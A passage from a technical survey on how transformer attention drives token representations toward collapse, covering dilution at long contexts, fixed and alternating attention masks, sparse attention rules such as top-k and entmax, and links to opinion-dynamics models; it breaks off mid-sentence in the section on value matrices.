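In the model of Chen and colleagues, sharp attention keeps tokens distinct because each token's highest attention score is with itself. With other query and key matrices, however, many tokens may have their highest score with the same token.

*Gaussian Self-Attention at Long Contexts* (Yang, 2026) analyses this case for tokens drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed number of features. The raw score of tokens i and j is x_j · (A x_i), where A is the matrix that combines queries and keys. The strength of A is its operator norm. Rows begin to concentrate on a few tokens when this strength reaches order √(ln N). The transition is gradual across tokens because a query with a larger projection onto the score directions concentrates earlier.

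The tokens that receive the most weight in each row depend on the rank of the score matrix. If the matrix has rank one, the scores in every row order the tokens along the same line. In the limit of very strong scores, half of the rows put all their weight on the token at one end of the line, and the other half put it all on the token at the other end. A single averaging step then leaves only two distinct vectors among the N tokens, even though the weights in each row are as concentrated as possible.

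With rank r of 2 or more, queries point in many directions and select more varied tokens. Yang proves that the probability of two random rows selecting the same token falls in proportion to (ln N)^(−(r−1)/2). This decline is slow, and for r = 3, going from 1,000 tokens to a million only halves the probability. Raising the score factor can therefore prevent dilution without keeping the tokens distinct.

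### Collapse between two sequences

"Representational collapse" can also mean that the representations of two different inputs converge, rather than those of the tokens within one input. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) study language models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. These models predict the next token from the last token's final vector. The researchers compare a sequence with a longer version that repeats its last token once, and prove that the two last-token vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if the influence of position fades with distance.

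Dilution causes this. If the extra token has weight a in the last row, all the other weights are multiplied by 1 − a, so the weights change by a total of 2a, which is at most 2e^Δ/N. Both sequences end in the same token, so its starting vector is also the same in both. One layer therefore produces nearly the same output for both, and the same reasoning applies to any fixed number of layers.

When a model has no position information and all its input tokens are identical, attention averages identical vectors and returns that same vector. The output is therefore the same for five tokens as for five thousand, so the model cannot count them.

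Rounding makes the effect matter at ordinary lengths. The bf16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a change of about 1/N in a number near 1 can disappear once N reaches a few hundred. In Gemma 7B, the vectors for two strings of ones that differed by a single digit were almost indistinguishable at around 50 digits. The vectors for strings of varied digits remained distinct at greater lengths, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well separated.

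Barbero and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. The theorem does not cover this pair of inputs, since the last digit is different rather than repeated. A hint to check carefully improved the answers considerably.

*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than the case of repeated last tokens. When every token attends to the whole input, changing one token changes the others by order 1/N, where N is the number of tokens. This estimate fails for models that attend only to earlier tokens, because the second or third token averages over very few others and can change a lot. The paper proves a continuity result for these models in a different way.

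Collapse between sequences requires a long input but not many layers. Tokens within a sequence can reach consensus even when the input is short, provided the model is deep enough. This consensus does not make unrelated inputs alike, because the tokens of each input can converge to a different vector.

The two kinds of collapse are related in the repeated-token case. The last token of the shorter sequence has the same vector as the second-to-last token of the longer one, because neither can attend to the repetition. Comparing the last tokens of the two sequences is therefore the same as comparing the last two tokens of the longer one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that collapse within a sequence implies collapse between the two. If every token is within D/2 of the mean vector, the last two are within D of each other. The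 converse fails, because the last two tokens can be close together while earlier ones remain far apart.

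## How do fixed attention masks change the long-run outcome?

An attention mask is a fixed list of forbidden token pairs. The network sets the score of each forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax, so the pair's weight is exactly zero at every layer and for every input. The weights are then no longer all positive, so the earlier convergence proof doesn't apply. Consensus may still follow, because one token can influence another through intermediate tokens over several layers.

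Under a mask, each permitted weight is still at least e^(−Δ)/n for a token that may attend to n tokens. Here, ε is a positive constant no larger than any permitted weight at any layer.

### Closed classes

The random walker moves from the last layer back to the first, jumping each time to a token that the current one attends to. A closed class is a set of tokens that the walker can never leave and in which it can get from any token to any other. Its tokens attend only to tokens in the class, so no token outside can affect them. Every mask has at least one closed class, because a walker moving among finitely many tokens must eventually get trapped in some set of them.

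If there are two closed classes, and every token starts at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, then each token in these classes only averages values equal to its own. The zeros and ones therefore last forever, whatever the weights are.

If there is only one closed class, the walker can reach its members from any starting token, so information from these members can reach every token, which makes them centre tokens. Conversely, if there is a centre token, the walker can reach it from any token, so every closed class contains it and there can be only one closed class.

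So if a mask lets every token attend to itself, the tokens reach consensus when there is one closed class, and several limits can persist when there are two or more. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) states this criterion for weights that never change. The psychologist John French had proposed similar conditions without proof, and the mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. In French's model, people take the plain mean of their own opinion and the opinions displayed to them, which is equivalent to masked attention with equal weights.

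In one of the tutorial's examples, persons 1 and 3 never change their minds, while person 2 weights all three opinions equally. Person 2 ends up halfway between the other two, so the group holds three different opinions although it has only two closed classes.

If the weights vary between layers, a token outside the closed classes may never settle. For example, tokens 1 and 3 could stay at 0 and 1 while token 2 keeps a weight of 0.2 on itself. If token 2 gives 0.6 to token 1 and 0.2 to token 3 in odd layers, and swaps those two weights in even layers, its value ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3.

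### Why self-loops matter

If two tokens attend only to each other, each layer swaps their values. Tokens at 0 and 1 move to 1 and 0, then back again, so they never converge to a common value even though they form a single closed class.

A small self-weight is enough to stop this. If each token gives weight 0.1 to itself and 0.9 to the other, each layer multiplies their difference by −0.8, so the tokens still change places, but the gap between them shrinks by a fifth.

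The problem arises only in discrete depth. In the continuous model, the difference between the two swapping tokens decays like e^(−2t). A discrete layer that moves each token a fraction h of the way toward the other multiplies their difference by 1 − 2h, so the difference fails to shrink only at h = 1, when the layer replaces each token completely with the other.

Self-loops are convenient but not necessary for collapse. Three tokens that each average the other two have no self-loops, but every layer multiplies their differences by −1/2. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) states that fixed weights lead to collapse if and only if there is a single closed class whose loop lengths, as in DeGroot's theorem, have no common divisor above one. The three tokens meet this condition because they have loops of lengths two and three, whereas the swap has only loops of even length.

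### A convergence theorem for masked attention

Wu and colleagues (2024) proved convergence for masked attention whose weights may change from layer to layer. Their Theorem 1 assumes their earlier limits on the query, key and value matrices, which guarantee a common lower bound ε. It also assumes that every token attends to itself and that the mask is the same at every layer and has at least one centre token.

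The rate depends on the radius r of the mask. For each centre token, count the layers its information needs to reach the farthest token. The radius is the smallest of these counts. The theorem measures the distance from X to the matrix whose rows all equal the mean token, and shows that after t layers this distance is at most

C(1 − ε^r)^(t/r),

where the constant C depends on the input and the value matrices.

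The proof tracks how one centre token c influences the others. A path of at most r steps leads from c to any token i, and self-loops at c can extend a shorter path to exactly r steps. Each step has a weight of at least ε, so after r layers the starting value of c has a weight of at least ε^r in the value of token i.

This is true for every i, so the product of the r attention matrices has a column whose entries are all at least ε^r. By the earlier shared-column argument, the r layers together multiply the diameter by at most 1 − ε^r. Applying this bound to every r layers gives the exponent t/r, and the constant C accounts for any layers left over. The value matrices act on features rather than on tokens. As long as their product stays bounded, they cannot restore differences that the averaging has removed.

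The printed proof uses either the fall of the largest value or the rise of the smallest, but one alone gives only a factor of 1 − ε^r/2. Adding the two gives the stated factor.

The argument uses only the self-loop at c, so the other tokens need not attend to themselves. *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?* (Dussolle and Liò, 2025) extends the theorem to attention over groups of three or more tokens, and requires a self-loop only at the centre token.

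The bound can be very loose because it accounts for the influence of only one centre token. Under full attention every token is a centre token, and the factor per layer is 1 − Nε rather than 1 − ε.

The same paper shows that normalization can change the outcome. For example, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* that tokens can end in two opposite clusters under a causal mask.

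The table applies the closed-class criterion to common masks in the pure averaging model.

| Mask | Closed classes | Radius | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | All tokens together | 1 | Consensus, with a contribution from every token |
| Causal: each token attends to itself and earlier tokens | Token 1 alone | 1 | Consensus at token 1's starting vector |
| Prefix: as causal, but the first K tokens also attend to one another | The first K tokens | 1 | Consensus at an average of the prefix |
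| Causal window: each token attends to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it | Token 1 alone | (N − 1)/(w − 1), rounded up | Consensus at token 1's starting vector |
| Ring: each token attends to itself and its two neighbours | All tokens together | N/2, rounded down | Consensus, with a contribution from every token |
| Disjoint blocks | One for each block | None, as there is no centre token | A separate consensus in each block |

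### The causal mask

Language models that generate text use the causal mask. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 and it never changes. Every other token's weight on token 1 is at least ε, which makes token 1 a shared column. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest distance between token 1 and any other token by at most 1 − ε.

This limit depends only on the first token, which in many models is a marker for the start of the text.

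Tokens can converge to the first token quickly when the weights are equal, so that token i gives 1/i to each of the first i tokens. If the tokens' values in one coordinate are 0, 1, 2, …, N − 1, then token i moves from i − 1 to the mean of the first i values, which is (i − 1)/2. Each layer therefore halves every value. Since every token except the first starts with a value of at least 1, the total weight that token i gives to those tokens after t layers is at most (i − 1)/2^t. For the last of 1,000 tokens, this is below 0.1% after 20 layers. Over the same 20 layers, the general factor 1 − ε, with ε = 1/1,000, guarantees only a 2% fall in the diameter.

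Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, bound the fading influence of each later token. After t layers, the weight that any token gives to the starting vector of token j is at most a constant times

(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, for j > 1.

A walker can reach token j only from j itself or from a later token. At each layer, each of the j − 1 tokens before j receives a weight of at least ε, and a walker that jumps to one of them can never return to j. The bound is therefore smaller for later tokens.

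The same paper tested small attention-only networks for this kind of bias. The networks read eight item–label pairs and then had to give the label of a queried item. In training, the answer was equally likely to be at any position. In the test sequences, the queried item appeared twice, with the correct label beside only one copy. Networks were more accurate when that copy came earlier, and this advantage grew with depth for every position encoding tested.

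Many models also penalize attention to distant tokens, as ALiBi does. With a penalty of m per position, a single layer favours recent tokens, but over many layers far more paths lead to a distant token than to a near one. For a fixed depth t, Wu, Wang and colleagues show that the accumulated weight on a token x positions back is, up to constant factors, the number of paths times e^(−mx). This product peaks at about x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, the peak is about 8 positions back for 10 layers and 41 positions back for 50.

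They also connect centre tokens with attention sinks. In earlier experiments with a sliding window, the sink appeared at the first token of the whole text, not of each window. Under a prefix mask, every prefix token became a sink. In both cases the sinks are the centre tokens. But the theorem concerns weight accumulated over many layers, whereas a sink receives a large weight within one layer, so this match does not explain how training produces sinks.

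### Sliding windows

A sliding window restricts each token to its neighbours. Place 12 tokens on a ring and let each take the plain mean of itself and the two beside it. The differences that last longest form a single wave around the ring, with values proportional to cos(2πi/12). Averaging with the two neighbours multiplies this wave by

λ₂ = (1 + 2 cos 30°)/3 ≈ 0.911,

which is the second eigenvalue of the attention matrix. It takes between seven and eight layers to halve the wave. Uniform full attention has a second eigenvalue of 0 and brings all the tokens together in one layer.

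The bound in Theorem 1 greatly overstates how many layers are needed. With ε = 1/3 and r = 6, it guarantees only that the diameter halves within about 3,000 layers.

The slowdown grows with the length of the ring. In a ring of 120 tokens, the longest-lasting wave takes about 758 layers to fall to half its amplitude if each token averages over three tokens, and about 50 layers if each token averages over eleven.

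If the tokens lie on a line instead, the end tokens have fewer neighbours and so contribute less to the consensus. For three tokens, the rows of attention weights are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the tokens' shares of the limit are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

Under a causal window, information moves forward through the text, and all tokens again converge to token 1's value. Suppose each token averages itself and the w − 1 tokens before it, or as many as exist. The second eigenvalue is then 1/2 for any w of at least 2, the same as for the full causal mask. A narrower window doesn't change this final rate of convergence, but it takes more layers to reach it. A random walk that traces a token's value back through the layers moves back (w − 1)/2 positions per layer on average. From token 1,000, it therefore needs about 2,000 layers to reach token 1 when w = 2, and about 200 when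 w = 11. Networks of ordinary depth have far fewer layers than most tokens would need.

### Does local attention slow collapse?

Wu and colleagues' bound, taken per layer, is (1 − ε^r)^(1/r), which increases with the radius r. They conclude that rank collapse should be slower for masks with a larger radius, and that this supports local attention. Dussolle and Liò repeat this conclusion and derive a trade-off from it, in which masks that slow collapse also make it harder for information to travel between distant tokens.

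The bound alone does not support this conclusion, because it is only an upper bound on the distance from consensus. A looser bound for one mask does not show that its tokens converge more slowly. The comparison also holds ε fixed, but a token that attends to fewer others usually gives each of them more weight. In the ring example, ε rises from 1/12 under uniform full attention to 1/3 under the window.

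A local mask can even speed up convergence. Suppose four tokens sit on a ring, and each token's attention score for the opposite token is 4.57 higher than its scores for itself and its two neighbours. Full attention then gives the opposite token a weight of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Opposite tokens nearly swap values, and if the weights stay the same at every layer, the slowest-decaying pattern of differences between tokens keeps 96% of its size per layer.

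Suppose a mask now blocks attention to the opposite token and leaves the other scores unchanged. The three remaining weights are 1/3 each, and the slowest-decaying pattern keeps only a third of its size per layer. The tokens converge much faster, even though the radius has risen from 1 to 2. With the new value of ε, even Theorem 1's bound falls, from 0.99 to 0.943 per layer.

The ring of 12 supports a narrower claim about actual convergence rates. When tokens on a ring spread their attention evenly, confining them to a small window slows convergence because differences across the ring can only disappear through many small local exchanges. A mask may also slow convergence when the weights are uneven, depending on which links it removes.

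Experiments by Wu and colleagues also support their conclusion. They passed 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through attention-only networks based on the language model BERT. They compared a full mask, a causal mask, a window with one neighbour on each side, and a window with only the previous token. The tokens converged under all four masks, but more slowly under the more local ones. In trained networks, a lower temperature slowed the initial collapse under every mask, most of all with global attention.

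This ordering applies to pure attention. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) shows that, with a residual connection, denser attention does not necessarily make tokens more alike, because the effect also depends on the value matrix.

### Disjoint blocks

If a mask divides the tokens into blocks with no attention between them, each block behaves like a separate input. When every token attends to its whole block, the earlier convergence proof applies within each block. Each layer then multiplies the diameter of a block of n tokens by at most 1 − nε, but nothing draws the blocks together.

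Hou and Tang prove the continuous-depth version in Proposition 4.1. They assume that, from some time onward, the attention matrix splits into separate blocks and the weights inside each block stay above a fixed positive bound. The token representations in each block then converge to a single vector for that block. If the attention weights within a block also stop changing, this vector is the weighted mean of the block's representations at the moment of separation, with weights given by the stationary distribution of the block's attention matrix.

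In this outcome, called block-wise consensus, tokens in the same block converge to the same vector, but different blocks can converge to different vectors. For example, a thousand tokens in four blocks converge to at most four distinct vectors, so the token matrix has rank at most four in the limit.

Hou and Tang's graph network learns which links to keep and which to suppress, and they use the proposition to describe an idealized version of it. The actual network gives suppressed links small positive weights, so its blocks only delay global consensus. They also point out that changing the sizes of the weights without changing which weights are zero cannot create new lasting patterns. For a fixed matrix in which every token can reach every other, averaging leaves a pattern unchanged only if every token has the same value, so lasting differences between blocks require links with exactly zero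 weight.

### Reconnecting blocks with a global token

Adding one token g to a mask with two separate blocks can restore consensus. The result depends on the direction of attention:

- If every token attends to g and g attends to every token, all tokens form one closed class and contribute to the consensus.
- If every token attends to g but g attends only to itself, g is the only closed class, and all tokens converge to its starting vector.
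- If g attends to every token but no other token attends to g, the two blocks remain closed. The global token collects information from both without passing any between them.

A global token g that every token attends to reduces the radius to 1, but its effect may still be slow. Suppose there are two blocks of four tokens, one starting at 1 and the other at −1, and each token spreads its attention equally over its own block and g. If g starts at 0 and attends equally to all nine tokens, it stays at 0, and each layer multiplies the gap between the blocks by 4/5. With 1,000 tokens per block, g receives only 1/1,001 of each token's attention, and the gap takes about 694 layers to halve. If g receives 30% of each token's attention instead, the gap halves within two layers.

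StreamingLLM, a method for running language models on long texts, uses a causal window but keeps a few initial tokens visible throughout. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) reports that there are usually about three to five of these tokens. Without them, a window of 512 tokens on a text of 32,768 has a radius of 65. With them, the radius is 1 because every token can attend to token 1 directly. If the initial tokens attract much attention, they can remove most of the delay that the window would otherwise cause.

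Longformer and BigBird, two models for long documents from 2020, combine local windows with global tokens, which attend to every token and which every token attends to. Wu and colleagues write that Mistral 7B uses a plain causal window.

### Masks that alternate between layers

Some models connect distant tokens by changing the mask from layer to layer. Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate between windowed and full causal attention. Swin Transformer, an image model, shifts its window boundaries between layers.

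Alternating two masks can produce consensus even when neither mask does so alone. Suppose four tokens have the values 1, 1, 0, 0. The first mask averages tokens 1 and 2 together, and tokens 3 and 4 together. The second averages tokens 2 and 3 and leaves the end tokens unchanged. Applying only the first mask changes nothing, and applying only the second gives 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 no matter how many times it is repeated. Applying the second and then the first gives 3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/4. This halves the diameter, and each further pair of layers halves it again.

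*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) gives a general condition under which tokens converge to consensus exponentially. Every nonzero weight and every self-weight must stay above a positive constant. There must also be a number T such that combining the permitted links of any T consecutive layers gives a graph with a centre token.

When causal windowed layers alternate with full causal layers, T = 2 is enough. Each full causal layer multiplies the largest distance from token 1 by at most 1 − ε, and the windowed layers never increase that distance because they only average tokens.

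## What if the zero weights depend on the tokens themselves?

A fixed mask removes the same token pairs for every input. Other sparse forms of attention set weights to zero according to the scores, so the support depends on the current token vectors and can change at every layer. Four rules of this kind are common:

- Top-k attention keeps the k highest scores in each row, applies softmax to them and gives every other token weight zero.
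- Sparsemax subtracts a threshold θ from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The value of θ is the one that makes the row sum to one.
- α-entmax, for α above 1, gives token j the weight max((α − 1)s_j − θ, 0)^(1/(α−1)), again with the θ that makes the row sum to one. Sparsemax is the case α = 2, and softmax is the limit as α falls to 1.
- Hardmax is the limit of softmax as the temperature τ goes to zero. The highest-scoring token gets all the weight, and tied tokens share it equally.

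The table applies these rules to one row with scores 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.

| Rule | Weights | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.474, 0.287, 0.174, 0.064 | 0 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.624, 0.292, 0.084, 0 | 1 |
| Sparsemax (θ = 1.25) | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Top-2 | 0.622, 0.378, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Hardmax | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

Sparsemax and top-2 keep the same two tokens here, but only top-2 always keeps two. Doubling the temperature halves the scores, and sparsemax then keeps three tokens, with weights 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083.

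No weight can exceed 1, so the highest score s_max must satisfy (α − 1)s_max − θ ≤ 1. *ADASPLASH-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to find θ quickly on graphics processors. The bound also implies that α-entmax gives zero weight to any token whose score is at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest. This gap is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax.

Large language models already use top-k selection; *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples. Huang and colleagues object that a fixed k assumes every token needs to attend to the same number of others. Their method selects blocks of tokens with α-entmax and applies softmax within the selection. On a 16,000-token input, its early layers kept more blocks than its middle layers, so the number of nonzero weights varied with depth.

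### Consensus without a connected layer

Under a fixed mask, the number of closed classes in a single graph determines the long-run outcome. When the zeros depend on the tokens, each layer has a new graph, and the tokens being averaged determine the next one.

In 2003, Ali Jadbabaie, Jie Lin and Stephen Morse studied a similar problem, in which agents move across a plane at equal speed and each repeatedly averages its direction with those of nearby agents. They proved that all directions converge if time divides into successive bounded stretches and the links that appear within each stretch together connect all the agents, even if the links at any single step do not.

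Luc Moreau extended the result to one-way links in 2005. He assumed the same condition that applied to alternating masks. For some fixed T, the combined links of any T consecutive layers have a centre token, and all self-weights and other nonzero weights share a positive lower bound.

The limit T matters when links run one way. Suppose tokens a and b start at 0 and token c starts at 1. Token b moves halfway towards c at each of three layers, and then c moves halfway towards b, which is 1/8 away. Next, b moves halfway towards a at each of four layers, and then a moves halfway towards b. If this pattern continues, with each stretch one layer longer than the last, a and c together move at most 1/8 and never meet. Every nonzero weight is at least 1/2, and the links still to come always connect all three tokens, but the waits between links grow without limit.

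Moreau showed that mutual links need no such limit, as long as the links from any layer onward together connect all the tokens. If they stop doing so, the tokens split from some layer onward into groups that never exchange weight again, and each group reaches its own consensus. Attention links are often not mutual, since token j can be among the top k for token i when i is not among the top k for j.

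Top-k attention satisfies the assumption about nonzero weights, but α-entmax need not. A nonzero top-k weight is at least e^(−Δ)/k, and often the bound is higher because the k highest scores can lie much closer together than the scores in the whole row. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* uses this smaller spread to explain why its top-k models often trained faster than models with full attention, while models with fixed masks did not. Under α-entmax, a weight falls continuously to zero as its score approaches the threshold. A link can therefore be present at every layer and still become too weak to close the gap, as in the earlier two-token example with shrinking weights.

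For top-k attention, the size of k can be enough to force consensus. Any two rows have at least 2k − N tokens in common, so if k is more than half of N,

κ(A) ≤ 1 − (2k − N)e^(−Δ)/k,

however the support changes. For smaller k, two closed classes are possible if each contains at least k tokens. The top-k methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison selected 4,096 tokens from contexts of about 16,000, which is well below half.

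In the pure averaging model, adding a causal mask makes top-k attention collapse for any k of at least 2. Every token after the first must then give a weight of at least e^(−Δ)/k to at least one earlier token. Token 1 never moves, so token 2 converges to it, then token 3 converges to the same vector, and so on through the sequence. Causal top-k attention therefore has the same limit as causal softmax attention, despite its zeros. Sparsemax, α-entmax and hardmax can avoid this limit because they allow a later token to give all its weight to itself.

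### How groups become separate

In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's 2002 model of opinions, links can disappear because each person averages their own opinion only with those within a distance r of it. If opinions are numbers on a line and a gap wider than r opens between neighbouring opinions, it never closes. People below the gap average only opinions from below it, so their highest opinion cannot rise, and likewise the lowest opinion above the gap cannot fall.

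Take four opinions at 0, 1, 3 and 4. With r = 1.5, the middle gap of 2 is too wide, and the opinions move to 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 3.5 and stay there. With r = 2, they move as follows:

| Step | Opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 0.50, 1.33, 2.67, 3.50 |
| 2 | 0.92, 1.50, 2.50, 3.08 |
| 3 | 1.64, 2.00, 2.00, 2.36 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Attention compares tokens by dot product rather than distance. The same split appears there with the four values shifted to −2, −1, 1 and 2, identity query and key matrices, and τ = 1. The two pairs mirror each other, so the next table lists only the positive pair.

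| Rule | Tokens 1 and 2 after one layer | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.59 and 1.87 | All four tokens at 0 |
| Top-2 | 1.73 and 1.88 | One pair near −1.82, the other near 1.82 |
| Sparsemax | 2 and 2 | One pair at −2, the other at 2 |
| Hardmax | 2 and 2 | One pair at −2, the other at 2 |

Softmax takes about 30 layers to bring the pairs within 0.2 of each other, and one more layer to bring them within about 0.002. Top-3 attention also leads to consensus, since each token attends to more than half of the four tokens.

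Whether α-entmax will keep two groups apart forever can sometimes be checked at the start. Suppose that

x · (y − z)/τ ≥ 1/(α − 1)

whenever x and y are starting tokens from the same group and z is a starting token from the other. Every token outside a group then scores too low to receive weight from inside it. As the groups evolve separately, each stays in its own convex hull. The expression on the left is linear in each of the three vectors, so its minimum over the hulls occurs at starting tokens, and the inequality continues to hold. In the example its smallest value is 2/τ, so sparsemax keeps the pairs apart at any depth if τ is at most 2. Softmax cannot do this at any positive temperature.

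Sparsemax can also become dense again. All the weights in a row are positive exactly when the gaps between each score and the row's lowest score add up to less than 1. At τ = 20 the four tokens meet this condition. The first layer halves them to −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, the second divides those values by 8, and the tokens converge to 0.

More generally, let D be the largest distance between tokens and B the bound on their length. If (N − 1)BD/τ is below 1, every sparsemax weight is at least (1 − (N − 1)BD/τ)/N. Averaging cannot increase D or B, so this lower bound continues to hold and the tokens converge to consensus. Sparsemax can preserve large differences between tokens, but it removes small ones. Top-k and hardmax do not become dense as the differences shrink, because dividing every token vector by 100 leaves the order of the scores, and hence the support, unchanged.

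### What hardmax does to the convex hull

*Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2025) proves a general version of this separation for hardmax. Each layer moves a token a fraction γ of the way to its highest-scoring token. The result assumes that every layer combines queries and keys with the same symmetric, positive definite matrix, and that each corner of the initial convex hull has a higher score with itself than with any other corner.

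The corners then never move. They divide the hull into cells, and within each cell the same corner scores highest. Each cell is convex, so a token that moves straight towards its cell's corner stays in the cell, and that corner remains its highest-scoring token. Each layer multiplies the token's distance from the corner by 1 − γ. The theorem excludes tokens that start on a boundary between cells.

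In the four-token example, the corners are −2 and 2 and the cells meet at 0. With γ = 1/2, the token at 1 moves to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The rule allows the support to change between layers, but here it stays the same from the first layer onward. With a fixed number of random Gaussian tokens in many dimensions, every token's highest score will almost certainly be with itself, so hardmax moves none of them and they don't merge. *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers* (2025) also analyses repeated hardmax layers and uses their clustering behaviour to design attention layers for its proofs.

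The condition on the query–key matrix is essential. If the matrix is negative definite instead, each token moves towards the token furthest in the opposite direction from the origin. Alcalde and colleagues prove that all tokens gather at the origin, provided the origin stays inside the tokens' convex hull and the step size shrinks with layer t as 2/(t + 2). Hardmax sets nearly every weight to zero in both cases, so sparsity alone does not keep tokens distinct.

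For low but positive temperatures τ, they study a random version in which the attention weights are jump probabilities. With high probability, tokens quickly come close to the corners and stay there for a time exponential in 1/τ. They eventually collapse to one point. Hardmax therefore describes softmax well over a long but finite number of layers.

### Entmax and long inputs

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* proposes α-entmax as a remedy for dilution. If k tokens share the highest score and all others score at least k^(−(α−1))/(α − 1) lower, each of the k gets weight 1/k and the rest get zero. The required gap does not depend on the number of tokens N. For 1.5-entmax with one top token the gap is 2, whereas softmax needs a gap that grows like ln N just to keep the top token's weight from shrinking.

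The paper measures concentration by entropy. For softmax over bounded scores, the ratio of entropy to ln N approaches 1 as N grows. A row with s nonzero weights has entropy at most ln s, so if s grows no faster than N^β under α-entmax, with β below 1, that ratio is at most β in the limit. Huang and colleagues note that the entropy of top-k attention is similarly at most ln k.

This result assumes that the support grows slowly, and whether it does depends on the scores. If all scores are equal, α-entmax spreads weight evenly over all N tokens, as softmax does. If the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, sparsemax keeps about √(2N) tokens, which is about 45 out of 1,000 or 1,414 out of a million.

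The paper also gives a counterexample to representational collapse, in the sense of two sequences becoming indistinguishable as they grow longer. It uses the comparison from Barbero and colleagues, in which the second sequence repeats the last token of the first. The last token has the single feature √0.5 ≈ 0.707 and all earlier tokens have feature 0. Under sparsemax:

- In the shorter sequence, the last token gives itself a weight near 1/2 and spreads the rest over the zeros, so its new value is about 0.354.
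- In the longer sequence, the two copies share all the weight, so the last token stays at 0.707.

The difference tends to 0.354 as the sequences grow, while under softmax it would tend to zero. The example does not fit the paper's assumption of a small support, because the last row of the shorter sequence has no zeros. Lowering all but one of the earlier tokens to −0.4 fixes this, leaving only two nonzero weights in the last row of each sequence and a difference of about 0.18.

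The calculation covers one layer. The paper also tests six-layer networks with residual connections on up to 16,384 tokens, and finds that the difference persists with α-entmax but vanishes with softmax.

Whether tokens within one sequence converge with depth is a separate question, and the counterexample does not prevent it. In the pure averaging model with a causal mask, the last token of a very long sequence of this kind is at 0.707 after one layer, then falls to 0.442, 0.087 and 0.0007 over the next three. The other tokens also end up at or very near 0. Two sequences can therefore be distinguishable after one layer, however long they are, and still reach the same consensus a few layers later.

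The paper's experiments suggest that exact zeros are not enough for long inputs either. Small models learned to recall associated items in sequences of 64 tokens and were then tested on sequences about 1,000 times longer. Accuracy was 3.0% with softmax, 9.3% with 1.5-entmax, and 95.3% with a version of entmax that also learns how to rescale the attention scores with length. At 256 times the training length, plain entmax was less accurate than softmax (66.8% against 80.2%).

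### Links that remember their state

Under α-entmax, a link disappears or returns as soon as its score crosses the threshold. Hou and Tang instead give each possible link in their graph network a hidden state u, which follows

du/dt = u − u³ + F.

A small neural network computes the force F from the features of the two nodes. When F is 0, the state settles at 1 (on) or −1 (off). Both kinds of state remain stable while F lies between about −0.385 and 0.385 (exactly ±2/(3√3)). A link that is on therefore stays on until F falls below −0.385, and then stays off until F rises above 0.385. This dependence on past states, called hysteresis, stops small fluctuations in the features from switching links back and forth.

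The network turns u into a link weight with a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−u/g)), where g is a positive constant. It then rescales each row to sum to one. The sigmoid makes the model trainable by gradient descent, but it is never zero. Hou and Tang prove that u stays bounded when F is bounded, so the sigmoid stays above a fixed positive number. In the averaging form of the model, the weights then have a uniform lower bound on all candidate links. If the graph of those links has only one closed class, the nodes still reach consensus.

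The delay can still be very long. With g = 0.1, a link at u = −1 has a sigmoid value of about 0.000045. If two equal groups have all their internal links on and all links between them off, the gap between the groups takes about 7,600 units of time to halve.

To test whether bistability helps, Hou and Tang replaced the equation for u with du/dt = F − u. This equation has only one stable state, u = F, so a link's past state has no lasting effect, but its weight still adapts to the features. Results worsened on all seven benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 66.2% on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, and from 86.3% to 83.2% on Cora, a citation network. The average error on ZINC, a set of molecules, rose from 0.078 to 0.145.

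These results support the design, but they do not isolate the effect of memory. The replacement also makes links less clearly on or off. For example, at F = 0.5 the original equation settles at u ≈ 1.19 and the replacement settles at 0.5. The benchmarks measure task performance rather than how similar the nodes become. The tested network also contains learned matrices, normalization and nonlinear functions that the consensus theorems do not cover.

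## Do value matrices, normalization and residual connections stop the collapse?

Value matrices, normalization, residual connections and feed-forward layers each break at least one premise of the convergence argument, but none of them rules out collapse. Whether the tokens still converge or stay apart at any depth depends on the weights.

Value matrices, normalization and residual connections can change the length of token vectors, so the distance between tokens alone no longer measures how similar they are. Two tokens one unit apart are very different if their vectors have length 1, but nearly identical if their vectors have length 1,000. Tokens collapse in relative terms when the distance between them divided by their length tends to zero.

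### Value matrices

With a value matrix V, the new vector of token i is V Σ_j A_ij x_j. This can lie outside the convex hull, so premise 1 fails. But attention mixes tokens while V mixes features, so the two operations can be carried out in either order. The result after L layers is what pure averaging with the same attention matrices would give, followed by all L value matrices. If D is the largest distance between starting tokens and ε_t the smallest weight at layer t, the largest distance after L layers is at most

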